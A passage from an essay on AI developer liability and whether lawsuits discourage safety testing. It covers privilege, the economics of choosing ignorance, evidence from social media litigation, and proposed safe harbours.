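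The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Jurors heard about MYST, the study the researchers had discussed in the disputed chats. It surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents, and found that parental supervision had little to do with how well teenagers controlled their social media use. The court's January ruling had kept the lawyers' messages about the study confidential, but not the study itself. On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)), and both companies appealed in July, according to 630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

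Nobody outside the jury rooms knows how much any one document mattered. But a compliance officer at a frontier developer should assume that jurors will see the company's test results, whether or not they see the legal advice about them.

### Keeping the science apart from the legal advice

Some companies try to protect an investigation from disclosure in court by having a law firm commission it. After hackers stole data on about 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank's law firm hired a security company to report on what had gone wrong. The security company already worked for the bank under a similar contract, and the bank gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have needed much the same document even without a lawsuit.

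Target did better after its 2013 data breach by running two investigations. The first was an ordinary investigation that found out how the hackers got in, and the plaintiffs received its results. A second team worked for Target's lawyers to help them advise on the lawsuits. In 2015 a federal court let Target withhold most of the second team's work.

A frontier developer could do the same with the deletions. The testing team would investigate the fault as it would any other, and the lawyers would commission extra work only when they needed it to give legal advice. If the lawyers commissioned all the testing to hide it, they would probably fail, as Capital One did. They might also leave the company with little evidence to show a jury, because a company can't normally use privileged advice to prove that it acted carefully while refusing to let the other side read that advice.

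Ordinary test records are more useful in court for another reason. The hearsay rules usually stop a company from using its own earlier statements to support its case, but they exempt records that staff make at the time as a regular part of their work. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway wanted to use a statement that a train driver had given two days after a crash at a level crossing. The driver had since died. The Supreme Court refused to treat the statement as a routine business record, because its main use was "in litigating, not in railroading". A tester's note from January 2027 should have a better chance of being admitted than a report the company orders after a customer sues.

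In practice, a developer could adopt these rules:

- The tester writes the finding before any lawyer edits it, in a system that saves every version.
- The tester separates what happened from what might explain it, and states how uncertain each is.
- A lawyer may correct errors or ask the author to mark a guess as a guess. If the lawyer wants to remove a result, the head of safety has to decide, and the original stays on file.
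- Legal questions go to the general counsel in a separate message, with the people who need the answer and nobody else.
- Anyone who disagrees can add an objection in their own words, and whoever makes the decision has to answer it in writing.

The last rule matters because an unanswered warning is probably the most damaging document a company can have. It proves that someone saw the danger, and the jury has to guess why nobody acted.

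### A bad note and a good one

Suppose an engineer posts this in a chat group of 40 people:

> PRIVILEGED. The agent is wiping customers' data and we're going to get sued. Honestly this is negligent. Legal wants the three deletions out of the release report, so I've changed it to "minor variance" and binned the old version. Let's not run that test again before launch.

Much of this is inaccurate. The agent has no customers yet, and the engineer isn't qualified to judge what counts as negligence. The label at the top probably has no effect, because the message isn't a request for legal advice. A lawyer who asked the engineer to correct those parts would be doing ordinary work. The rest is much more serious, because the engineer has repeated a lawyer's instruction to hide a result, destroyed the original report and proposed to stop looking. If the company already expected a lawsuit, a judge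 would have good reason to apply the crime-fraud exception, even under California's test.

A better record of the same finding might look like this:

> **Finding 31, version 1 (lead tester, 11 January 2027).** We ran version 4 of the agent on 500 different clean-up jobs with the confirmation step off. In three of them (jobs 112, 305 and 431), it deleted data we had told it to keep. In job 305, it repeated the instruction before deleting the data. I have archived the logs, the prompts and the snapshot. We don't know why this happens. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12% to 1.74%, and we haven't tried jobs longer than ten minutes. My guess is that shared folders confuse the agent. Two of the three failed jobs used them, but so did 140 jobs that went well, so that could easily be chance. I think we should do 3,000 more runs before release. **Version 2 (head of safety, 25 January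 2027).** I have read the three logs. The committee has approved release on the conditions in its paper, without waiting for the extra runs. The weekly audit of real tasks should also show whether customers read the confirmation prompts. The lead tester still disagrees, and I have attached her objection.

A plaintiff would certainly quote "We don't know why this happens" and the tester's request for more runs. The company could answer with the head of safety's reasons, written before anyone was hurt. Jurors might not accept them, because the extra runs would have delayed the release by only three weeks.

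## Whether liability makes firms learn more or less about their models

A customer suing the developer can quote "We don't know why this happens" only because the developer ran 500 jobs and wrote down the result. If the developer had skipped the test, it would have no note to hand over. It might still be liable, because courts can hold a company to what reasonable testing would have revealed, but the customer's case would be much harder to prove. Since the 1990s, economists and lawyers have argued about whether this leads companies to avoid learning how dangerous their products are.

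### Why a company might prefer not to know

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) analysed a company that doesn't know how dangerous its activity is but can pay to find out. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm it causes, so information is worth as much to it as to society, and it buys the right amount. Under negligence, it still has a good reason to investigate if courts ask what a reasonable company would have found out. But if courts ask only whether it was careful given what it knew, it can protect itself from liability by not investigating.

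The good result under strict liability depends on victims being able to prove what harmed them and the company being able to pay. People harmed by toxic products often can't prove it. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical needs scientific research linking the two, and the manufacturer is usually the only party able to pay for that research. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) argues that requiring victims to prove causation gives manufacturers "immunity for ignorance". A manufacturer that does the research faces a "penalty for knowledge", because a bad result gives plaintiffs the evidence they lacked. Margaret Berger reached a similar conclusion that year in *Eliminating General Causation*, which Ramakrishnan cites.

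Wagner reported that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals on the market. The theory predicts this gap, but the figure doesn't prove that lawsuits caused it. Wagner blames liability rules only partly, along with market and regulatory failures, and she knew of no earlier study that had measured how liability affects this kind of testing.

She also separates uncertainty that ordinary testing could resolve from uncertainty that science can't resolve. Researchers would have to feed a chemical to three million animals, and keep three million more for comparison, to show with 95% confidence that it causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, and nobody will do that. Three million short runs of an AI agent would cost far less, so a developer has less excuse for not knowing about a rare fault. But some AI questions can't be tested directly, for the same ethical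 reason that researchers can't feed people a suspected poison. For example, they can't let novices build a real biological weapon to see how much a model helps.

### The price of one test

Suppose a developer can spend $1 million to test a model for a defect. There is a 10% chance that the defect exists, and if it does, it will cause $50 million of harm unless the developer spends $5 million fixing it. On average, testing for the defect and fixing it if it exists costs $1.5 million and prevents $5 million of harm.

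The developer will compare that $1.5 million with the damages it expects to pay if it doesn't test. If victims can prove causation only 20% of the time without the developer's results, not testing costs an average of $1 million (10% × 20% × $50 million), which is $500,000 less than testing. If courts shift the burden of proof so that victims succeed 80% of the time, not testing costs an average of $4 million, and testing is much cheaper. The two options cost the same when victims succeed 30% of the time.

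A repair may not remove all the harm. If it leaves a fifth, and victims who obtain the developer's own test results win 80% of the time, liability for the remaining harm adds $0.8 million to the average cost of testing.

| Victims' chance of success if the developer never tests | 20% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $1.0 million | $2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Test, with a complete repair | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
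| Test, with a repair that leaves a fifth of the harm | $2.3 million | $2.3 million | $2.3 million |

In the middle column, the developer tests if it expects a complete repair, but not if it expects to pay for harm that remains after the repair. Under negligence, though not under strict liability, a jury might excuse that remaining harm because the developer had tested the model and done what it reasonably could. Wagner complains that courts don't reliably protect even a manufacturer with an exemplary testing programme, so in practice the developer may still face the $0.8 million under negligence.

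A weak test also gives firms more reason to remain ignorant. If it catches the defect only half the time, even a complete repair makes testing benefit the firm only when victims would win more than 50% of their claims had it not tested.

Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, also points out that big legal penalties take years to arrive, and that many details of the Cambridge Analytica scandal emerged nearly ten years before Meta's $25 billion penalty. If the developer expects to pay in ten years and discounts future costs by 10% a year, the $4 million in the table is worth about $1.54 million today, barely more than the cost of testing and fixing.

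### Which AI harms leave evidence behind

Wagner accepts that her argument may not apply when an injury appears soon after exposure or clearly points to one cause. Many AI injuries are like this. Adam Raine's parents could read what ChatGPT had said to him without seeing any of OpenAI's tests, and an online shop that loses its order book will probably notice the same day. For harms like these, victims' chances of winning a lawsuit don't depend so heavily on the developer's research, and the developer is less likely to benefit from staying ignorant.

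Victims of other AI harms may never learn that a model was involved. For example, a model might gradually make lonely users more dependent on it, or give a weapons project some of the help it needs. A developer that cared only about money would have the strongest reason to avoid studying these harms.

Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for frontier AI than for most dangerous products. Regulators can demand tests or reports from makers of cars and chemicals, and he saw no comparable system for AI. New statutes in California and the EU have narrowed that gap, though California's sets no standard for how good a test has to be. He also describes a problem that is harder to fix. A few companies hold so much of the expertise and information that society depends on them to discover the risks, and some of the worst risks are still poorly understood.

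Liability can also affect how a company releases a model. Publishing the weights makes it harder for victims of an attack to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that the riskier kind of release can therefore be the legally safer one. Under negligence, the developer has to weigh this advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release itself careless, while under strict liability nothing offsets it.

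This is why he doubts that strict liability would solve the problem, although it does better in Shavell's model. The two disagree less than they seem to. In the invented case, if victims could always prove causation, ignorance would cost the developer the full $5 million under strict liability, so it would test. But if proof depends on the developer's own research, strict liability makes that research riskier to have, because a plaintiff needs to prove little beyond causation. Negligence has a drawback too, because a plaintiff can also use the research to prove that the company knew of the danger and failed to act.

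### How lawsuits bring facts out

Lawsuits can also produce information. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argued in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022) that negligence does this better than strict liability. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness must investigate what the company tested, who objected and which precautions it rejected. Under strict liability, the plaintiff can win without proving any of that and so has less reason to investigate. Ramakrishnan cites research on car recalls which found that lawyers for injured people directly helped uncover defects.

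He accepts the argument but doesn't think it justifies making every plaintiff investigate. Someone with a strong claim shouldn't have to pay for expensive research just because the public would benefit. Plaintiffs have another reason to investigate, since evidence of serious wrongdoing can lead to punitive damages. The suits against OpenAI support his view. Several allege in detail that the company rushed its safety testing, though the plaintiffs still have to prove it.

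Information from lawsuits usually comes out only after people have been hurt, and if the parties settle early, the public may learn very little.

Some researchers think the fear of creating evidence is mistaken, because good records lower a company's legal exposure. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that thorough documentation could make frontier AI safer and also reduce developers' costs. They argue that strict documentation standards for aviation software have helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. They also cite research by Decker and Rauhut on nuclear security, in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can significantly reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. By contrast, before the Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear industry practised what other researchers called "strategic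 overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

In the *Raine* case, OpenAI's answer to the complaint uses its records as a defense, citing a published safety scorecard as proof that GPT-4o passed its tests. It is unknown whether that will persuade a jury. Interviews with judges and insurers are weaker evidence than the outcomes of actual cases, and companies with good records may simply be safer. Most likely, records help a company that acted on what it found and hurt one that didn't. A developer deciding whether to run a test doesn't yet know whether the record will help or hurt.

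### What happened when governments protected self-audits

The best evidence on legal protection for self-criticism comes from environmental law. In the 1990s, about half of the American states passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits confidential, reduced penalties for violations that companies reported themselves, or did both. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected a confidentiality privilege but offered to reduce fines. It normally waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through regular auditing, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. If a company meets the other conditions but finds the violation by chance, the EPA cuts the punitive part by 75%.

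A 1998 survey of industrial plants by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that the state laws had increased auditing. But *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that plants regulated under the Clean Air Act were more likely to report their own violations if they had immunity, and also if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Promises of leniency seem to work better when a company thinks it might otherwise get caught.

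Firms can report more violations without reporting the ones that matter. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared self-reported violations with those the EPA found. The self-reported ones were typically minor, such as missing paperwork. However, Toffel and Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that plants that reported their own violations later improved their compliance. The plants chose whether to report, so the better-run ones may have been more willing to do so.

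A plant that audits itself usually knows which rules it might be breaking, but in the most valuable AI research, developers look for dangers that no rule covers. The studies of these plants are therefore better evidence of whether developers would report known faults than of whether they would look for new ones.

### What social media companies learned and kept quiet

Social media companies have faced both large lawsuits and a legal duty to report risks, so their experience is probably the closest to what AI developers can expect. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026), a CNBC article published after the March 2026 verdicts against Meta, describes how the company hired social scientists more than a decade ago, partly to show that it took risks seriously. Their work then became evidence against it. According to TechDefused, Brian Boland,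 a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said that research teams had once worked fairly freely but no longer seemed to. TechDefused also reports that some technology companies have cut internal safety research and restricted outside academics' access.

This is weak evidence that lawsuits caused the cuts. It rests largely on the impressions of a former executive, and companies also cut staff to save money. Nobody has published a count of the studies companies skipped for fear of a lawsuit, and such a count would be very hard to make.

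In July 2026, Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, told a Tennessee jury about a large internal study of young Instagram users' harmful experiences. He said Meta stopped the key findings from circulating even among its own employees and never told parents or the public (Dinzeo, 2026). In August, states suing Meta showed a federal jury a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that lawyers were removing teen safety information from material for executives to avoid litigation risk (MLex, 2026).

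If the employees were right, the fear of lawsuits kept research from the public and also kept information from the people who could have changed the product. That is worse than not publishing, because a company can't fix faults those people don't know about.

Even so, Meta had done the research. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) shows how much data social media companies had collected by comparing Meta's and TikTok's 2025 risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act with internal documents and expert reports released in American lawsuits. The EU reports describe safety tools such as screen-time limits and break reminders, but the internal documents show that very few minors used such tools, in many cases fewer than 2%. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't turn on an optional break reminder, and TikTok's leaders had at first required that new screen-time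 tools cut use by no more than 5%.

Little of this appeared in the EU reports, although the Digital Services Act requires companies to take effective measures against the risks they identify. Lack of data does not explain the gap. In 2023, Meta found internally that one Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months, and that 22% of those recommendations led to a follow request (Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design in Harm*). *Measuring Risk II*, the institute's later study of Snap and YouTube, also concludes that companies lack motivation and transparency more than technical ability.

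The comparison is limited because most of the released documents support plaintiffs' arguments, and Chapman and Steinberg didn't analyse the depositions, in which employees might have given a different account. But it suggests that the threat of liability had not stopped these companies from measuring harm. They already tracked their users closely for commercial reasons, and much of the evidence came from that tracking. The public learned the details through discovery, which revealed more than a reporting duty had.

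An AI company measures whether customers keep using its chatbot because that affects revenue, and in doing so it will find some evidence of dependence or distress. It has no comparable commercial reason to measure whether a model can deceive its overseers or help someone create a pandemic virus.

### What AI developers still publish

Liability has not stopped AI developers from publishing findings that could be used against them. Anthropic published its view that Mythos 5 could materially increase the chances of a bioweapons project. About two months after the Raine family sued OpenAI, the company disclosed how many users discuss suicide each week. It also published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident that state attorneys general then cited against it. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, after the first chatbot suits had begun.

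These disclosures are good evidence against the strongest version of the theory. They are less helpful for judging whether developers would publish more without the threat of lawsuits. California now requires large developers to publish some of this information, so the later system cards aren't entirely voluntary. Developers also rarely publish the test protocols that outsiders would need to check a result, though the reason may be to protect trade secrets or keep details from attackers.

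One could look for a chilling effect by comparing what developers publish about mental health and about biology. Many families have sued AI developers over suicides, but nobody has yet sued one over a pandemic. If fear of liability shapes what developers publish, they should become noticeably more guarded about mental health than about biology over the next few years. OpenAI's disclosure about suicide is slight evidence against that prediction, but a single disclosure can't show a trend.

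### Lawsuits or bad publicity

Companies would have reasons to avoid bad news even if nobody could sue them. Ramakrishnan thinks that market pressure causes much of the problem and that lawsuits make it worse. At the Tennessee trial, a senior Meta data analyst said the company shouldn't publish its user research because a famous leak had shown that people would misinterpret it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). The analyst was worried about reputation, whereas the Instagram employees' complaint about lawyers was explicitly about litigation.

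In the invented case, if nobody could sue, the developer would test only if it expected an accident to cost it more than $15 million in lost business (10% × $15 million = $1.5 million). A company whose customers can easily leave might test for that reason alone. But if the defect would probably hurt strangers, the developer might lose few customers and decide not to test. Publicity can also discourage testing. If news of the defect would get out and cost $10 million in sales even after a repair, the average cost of testing rises by $1 million.

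Legal and reputational pressures are hard to separate because lawsuits generate publicity. The audit studies provide some evidence, since immunity removes a penalty but doesn't protect a company's reputation. Immunity seems to have helped only somewhat, which fits the view that companies worried about more than fines. If so, a reform that deals only with lawsuits would leave part of the problem in place.

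### Making companies look

One group of remedies increases firms' liability when they fail to investigate risks. Wagner originally proposed shifting the burden of proof, so that a manufacturer that had not done basic testing would have to show that its product didn't cause the harm. Berger would have gone further by making companies liable for failing to develop and share important information about risks, without requiring victims to prove that the product could cause their illness. Either rule could move the developer from the left column of the table towards the right.

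The drawback is that companies would sometimes pay for harm they didn't cause. In the invented case, there is a 90% chance that the model has no defect. If people with unrelated losses of the same size won 5% of the time against the developer of an untested but harmless model, not testing would cost the developer another $2.25 million on average. That would encourage testing, but it could also keep useful products off the market.

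In a later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) argues that companies should have to investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning, as well as disclose what they know. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which a court could make a defendant produce missing research. A class action settlement approved in 2005 shows how this might work. DuPont had contaminated drinking water in Ohio and West Virginia with a chemical called C8, and under the settlement three independent epidemiologists investigated its effects, using data from about 69,000 people. By 2012 they had found probable links to six diseases, and DuPont had agreed not to dispute in class members' later suits that C8 could cause them. In 2017 DuPont and a former subsidiary agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,500 claims.

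The lawsuit produced an impressive amount of knowledge, but that took about seven years, by which time a frontier model would be several generations out of date. A similar process for AI would have to be much faster, perhaps by requiring the developer to preserve the model and pay an outside team to test it within three months.

Legislators could instead require tests before release. This avoids waiting for an injury, but someone has to decide which tests count, and companies may run only those tests. After three rounds of the risk assessments that the EU requires of social media companies, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law found that the assessments were unlikely to provide meaningful transparency (EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). An AI law could do better by requiring companies to report their results and letting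 regulators see the underlying data.

According to an abstract of another article by Wagner in the Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public*, when the stakes are high, companies will also spend money discrediting public research that suggests their activities are harmful. A duty to test would do little to prevent this unless independent researchers also had access and secure funding.

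### Extra damages and outside evaluators

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages if a developer harms someone and didn't discover and disclose the incident, or didn't make a reasonable effort to. In the invented case, a similar penalty could apply to not testing before release. If victims succeed 20% of the time, total damages of just over one and a half times the harm would make testing cheaper than not testing. But if injuries are so hard to trace that victims succeed only 2% of the time, damages would have to exceed 15 times the harm, far above the triple damages that some American statutes allow.

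A duty to investigate also requires judges to decide, after an accident, what the developer should have examined. A developer worried about liability might order hundreds of pointless tests and publish all the results, which would make the important ones harder to find.

A simpler rule, which Ramakrishnan supports, would allow extra damages against a developer that hadn't hired competent, independent evaluators. Courts could check this fairly easily, and the rule would give evaluators more bargaining power. It would also create a market for lenient evaluators, so a legislature would have to define independence carefully. After a catastrophe, Ramakrishnan would consider making such a developer's officers and directors personally liable as well. This might get directors' attention where company liability doesn't, especially if the company would be bankrupt anyway. But it could discourage careful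 people from serving, and it would have much less effect if insurance covered the damages.

His most unusual proposal would penalise a developer that caused a catastrophe if it had left out a concrete precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the catastrophe. Developers would then have a strong reason to study their competitors' safety work. But companies might become reluctant to be the first to adopt an expensive precaution, or their competitors might press them not to disclose it.

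Ramakrishnan doesn't think any of these changes would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now says such capabilities are emerging, and that the law must require developers to investigate risks and independent experts or officials to check their work before anyone is hurt.

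### Protecting companies that look

Other remedies reduce the legal risk of knowing more about a model. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, describes two kinds of safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes liability for firms that meet stated conditions. In the first, developers could accept a central regulator in exchange for immunity or firm limits on liability. In the second, they could earn protection by following best practices set by the industry or a standards body, or ignore those practices and risk being held liable in court. Ball worries that politics would distort the regulator's work in the first, and that courts would gradually erode the protection in the second.

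Suppose that, in the invented case, a safe harbour removes all liability for a developer that tests the model and makes the best available repair, which leaves a fifth of the harm. The cost of testing falls from $2.3 million to $1.5 million. If victims would succeed less than 30% of the time against a developer that hadn't tested, not testing is still cheaper, so the developer won't test. If they would succeed more than 46% of the time, the developer would have tested anyway, and the safe harbour only takes compensation away from victims. The safe harbour improves the decision only between those figures, where it leads the developer to test when it otherwise wouldn't have.

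A legislature could widen that range by combining a safe harbour with Wagner's shift in the burden of proof. Developers that tested properly would get protection, and those that didn't would find lawsuits harder to defend. The audit studies are consistent with this approach, since immunity and enforcement both seemed to increase reporting.

Ball would prefer that AI systems negotiate contracts dividing the risks between a developer and its business customers, in return for protection from tort claims. A florist might get generous terms and a hospital much stricter ones. The contracts could include compensation for people outside them, but those people would take no part in the negotiation, so lawmakers would have to set minimum terms. Ball doesn't think such contracts would suit catastrophes, and he thinks liability alone has only a weak effect on how companies prepare for them. For catastrophes,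 Kierans and colleagues look to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. They argue that a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept strict safety standards, but acknowledge that a cap doesn't reduce the possible harm.

A privilege for safety research would be narrower, because victims could still sue but couldn't use certain documents. Congress has created a similar privilege for records of dangerous roads. States had worried that if they listed their most hazardous locations to get federal money for repairs, crash victims would use the lists against them before the repairs were finished, so Congress barred such material from discovery and evidence. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), where a man sued after his wife died at a dangerous junction, the Supreme Court upheld the statute but read it narrowly, to protect information that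 an agency had compiled for the federal programme but not police accident reports that the sheriff had collected for other reasons.

An AI law could use the same distinction by protecting the analysis a developer writes for a government safety programme, while leaving the logs and incident reports available to plaintiffs. If this privilege cut victims' chances of winning lawsuits over the remaining harm from 80% to 40%, the average cost of testing would fall from $2.3 million to $1.9 million, and the developer in the middle column would test.

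A broad privilege would harm victims and the public. The online shop could get the three logs but would have to pay an expert to repeat work the developer had already done. The privilege could also have hidden much of the internal data that Chapman and Steinberg used. A safer rule would protect only analysis that the developer promptly shares with a regulator, and would end that protection if the developer didn't fix a serious fault by a fixed date.

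### Bills that reward publication

Some bills would protect developers from liability mainly in exchange for publishing documents. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers immunity from many civil claims when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI product and an error harms a client. To qualify, developers would have to publish a model card and the main instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and keep both up to date. The immunity wouldn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

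A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, concerned much larger harms, including incidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. It would protect a frontier developer that had published its safety protocol and transparency reports, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, although Illinois has separately enacted its law requiring independent audits.

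Supporters can argue that these bills would give the public more information and spare developers from ruinous suits over risks they handled responsibly. Customers and journalists could also notice if a published report left out an obvious test. But the bills' exceptions for recklessness could discourage the research that matters most. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it is hard to prove against a company that never learned about the risk. If the developer in the invented case could get immunity by publishing a report, its cheapest choice would be to publish one without running the test.

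A better rule would protect a developer only if it had run specified tests, given the full results to an independent evaluator, and fixed or disclosed any serious fault the tests revealed. A developer that skipped the $1 million test would lose its protection. But skipping the test would still save it money if victims succeeded only 20% of the time, unless the law also made ignorance more expensive.
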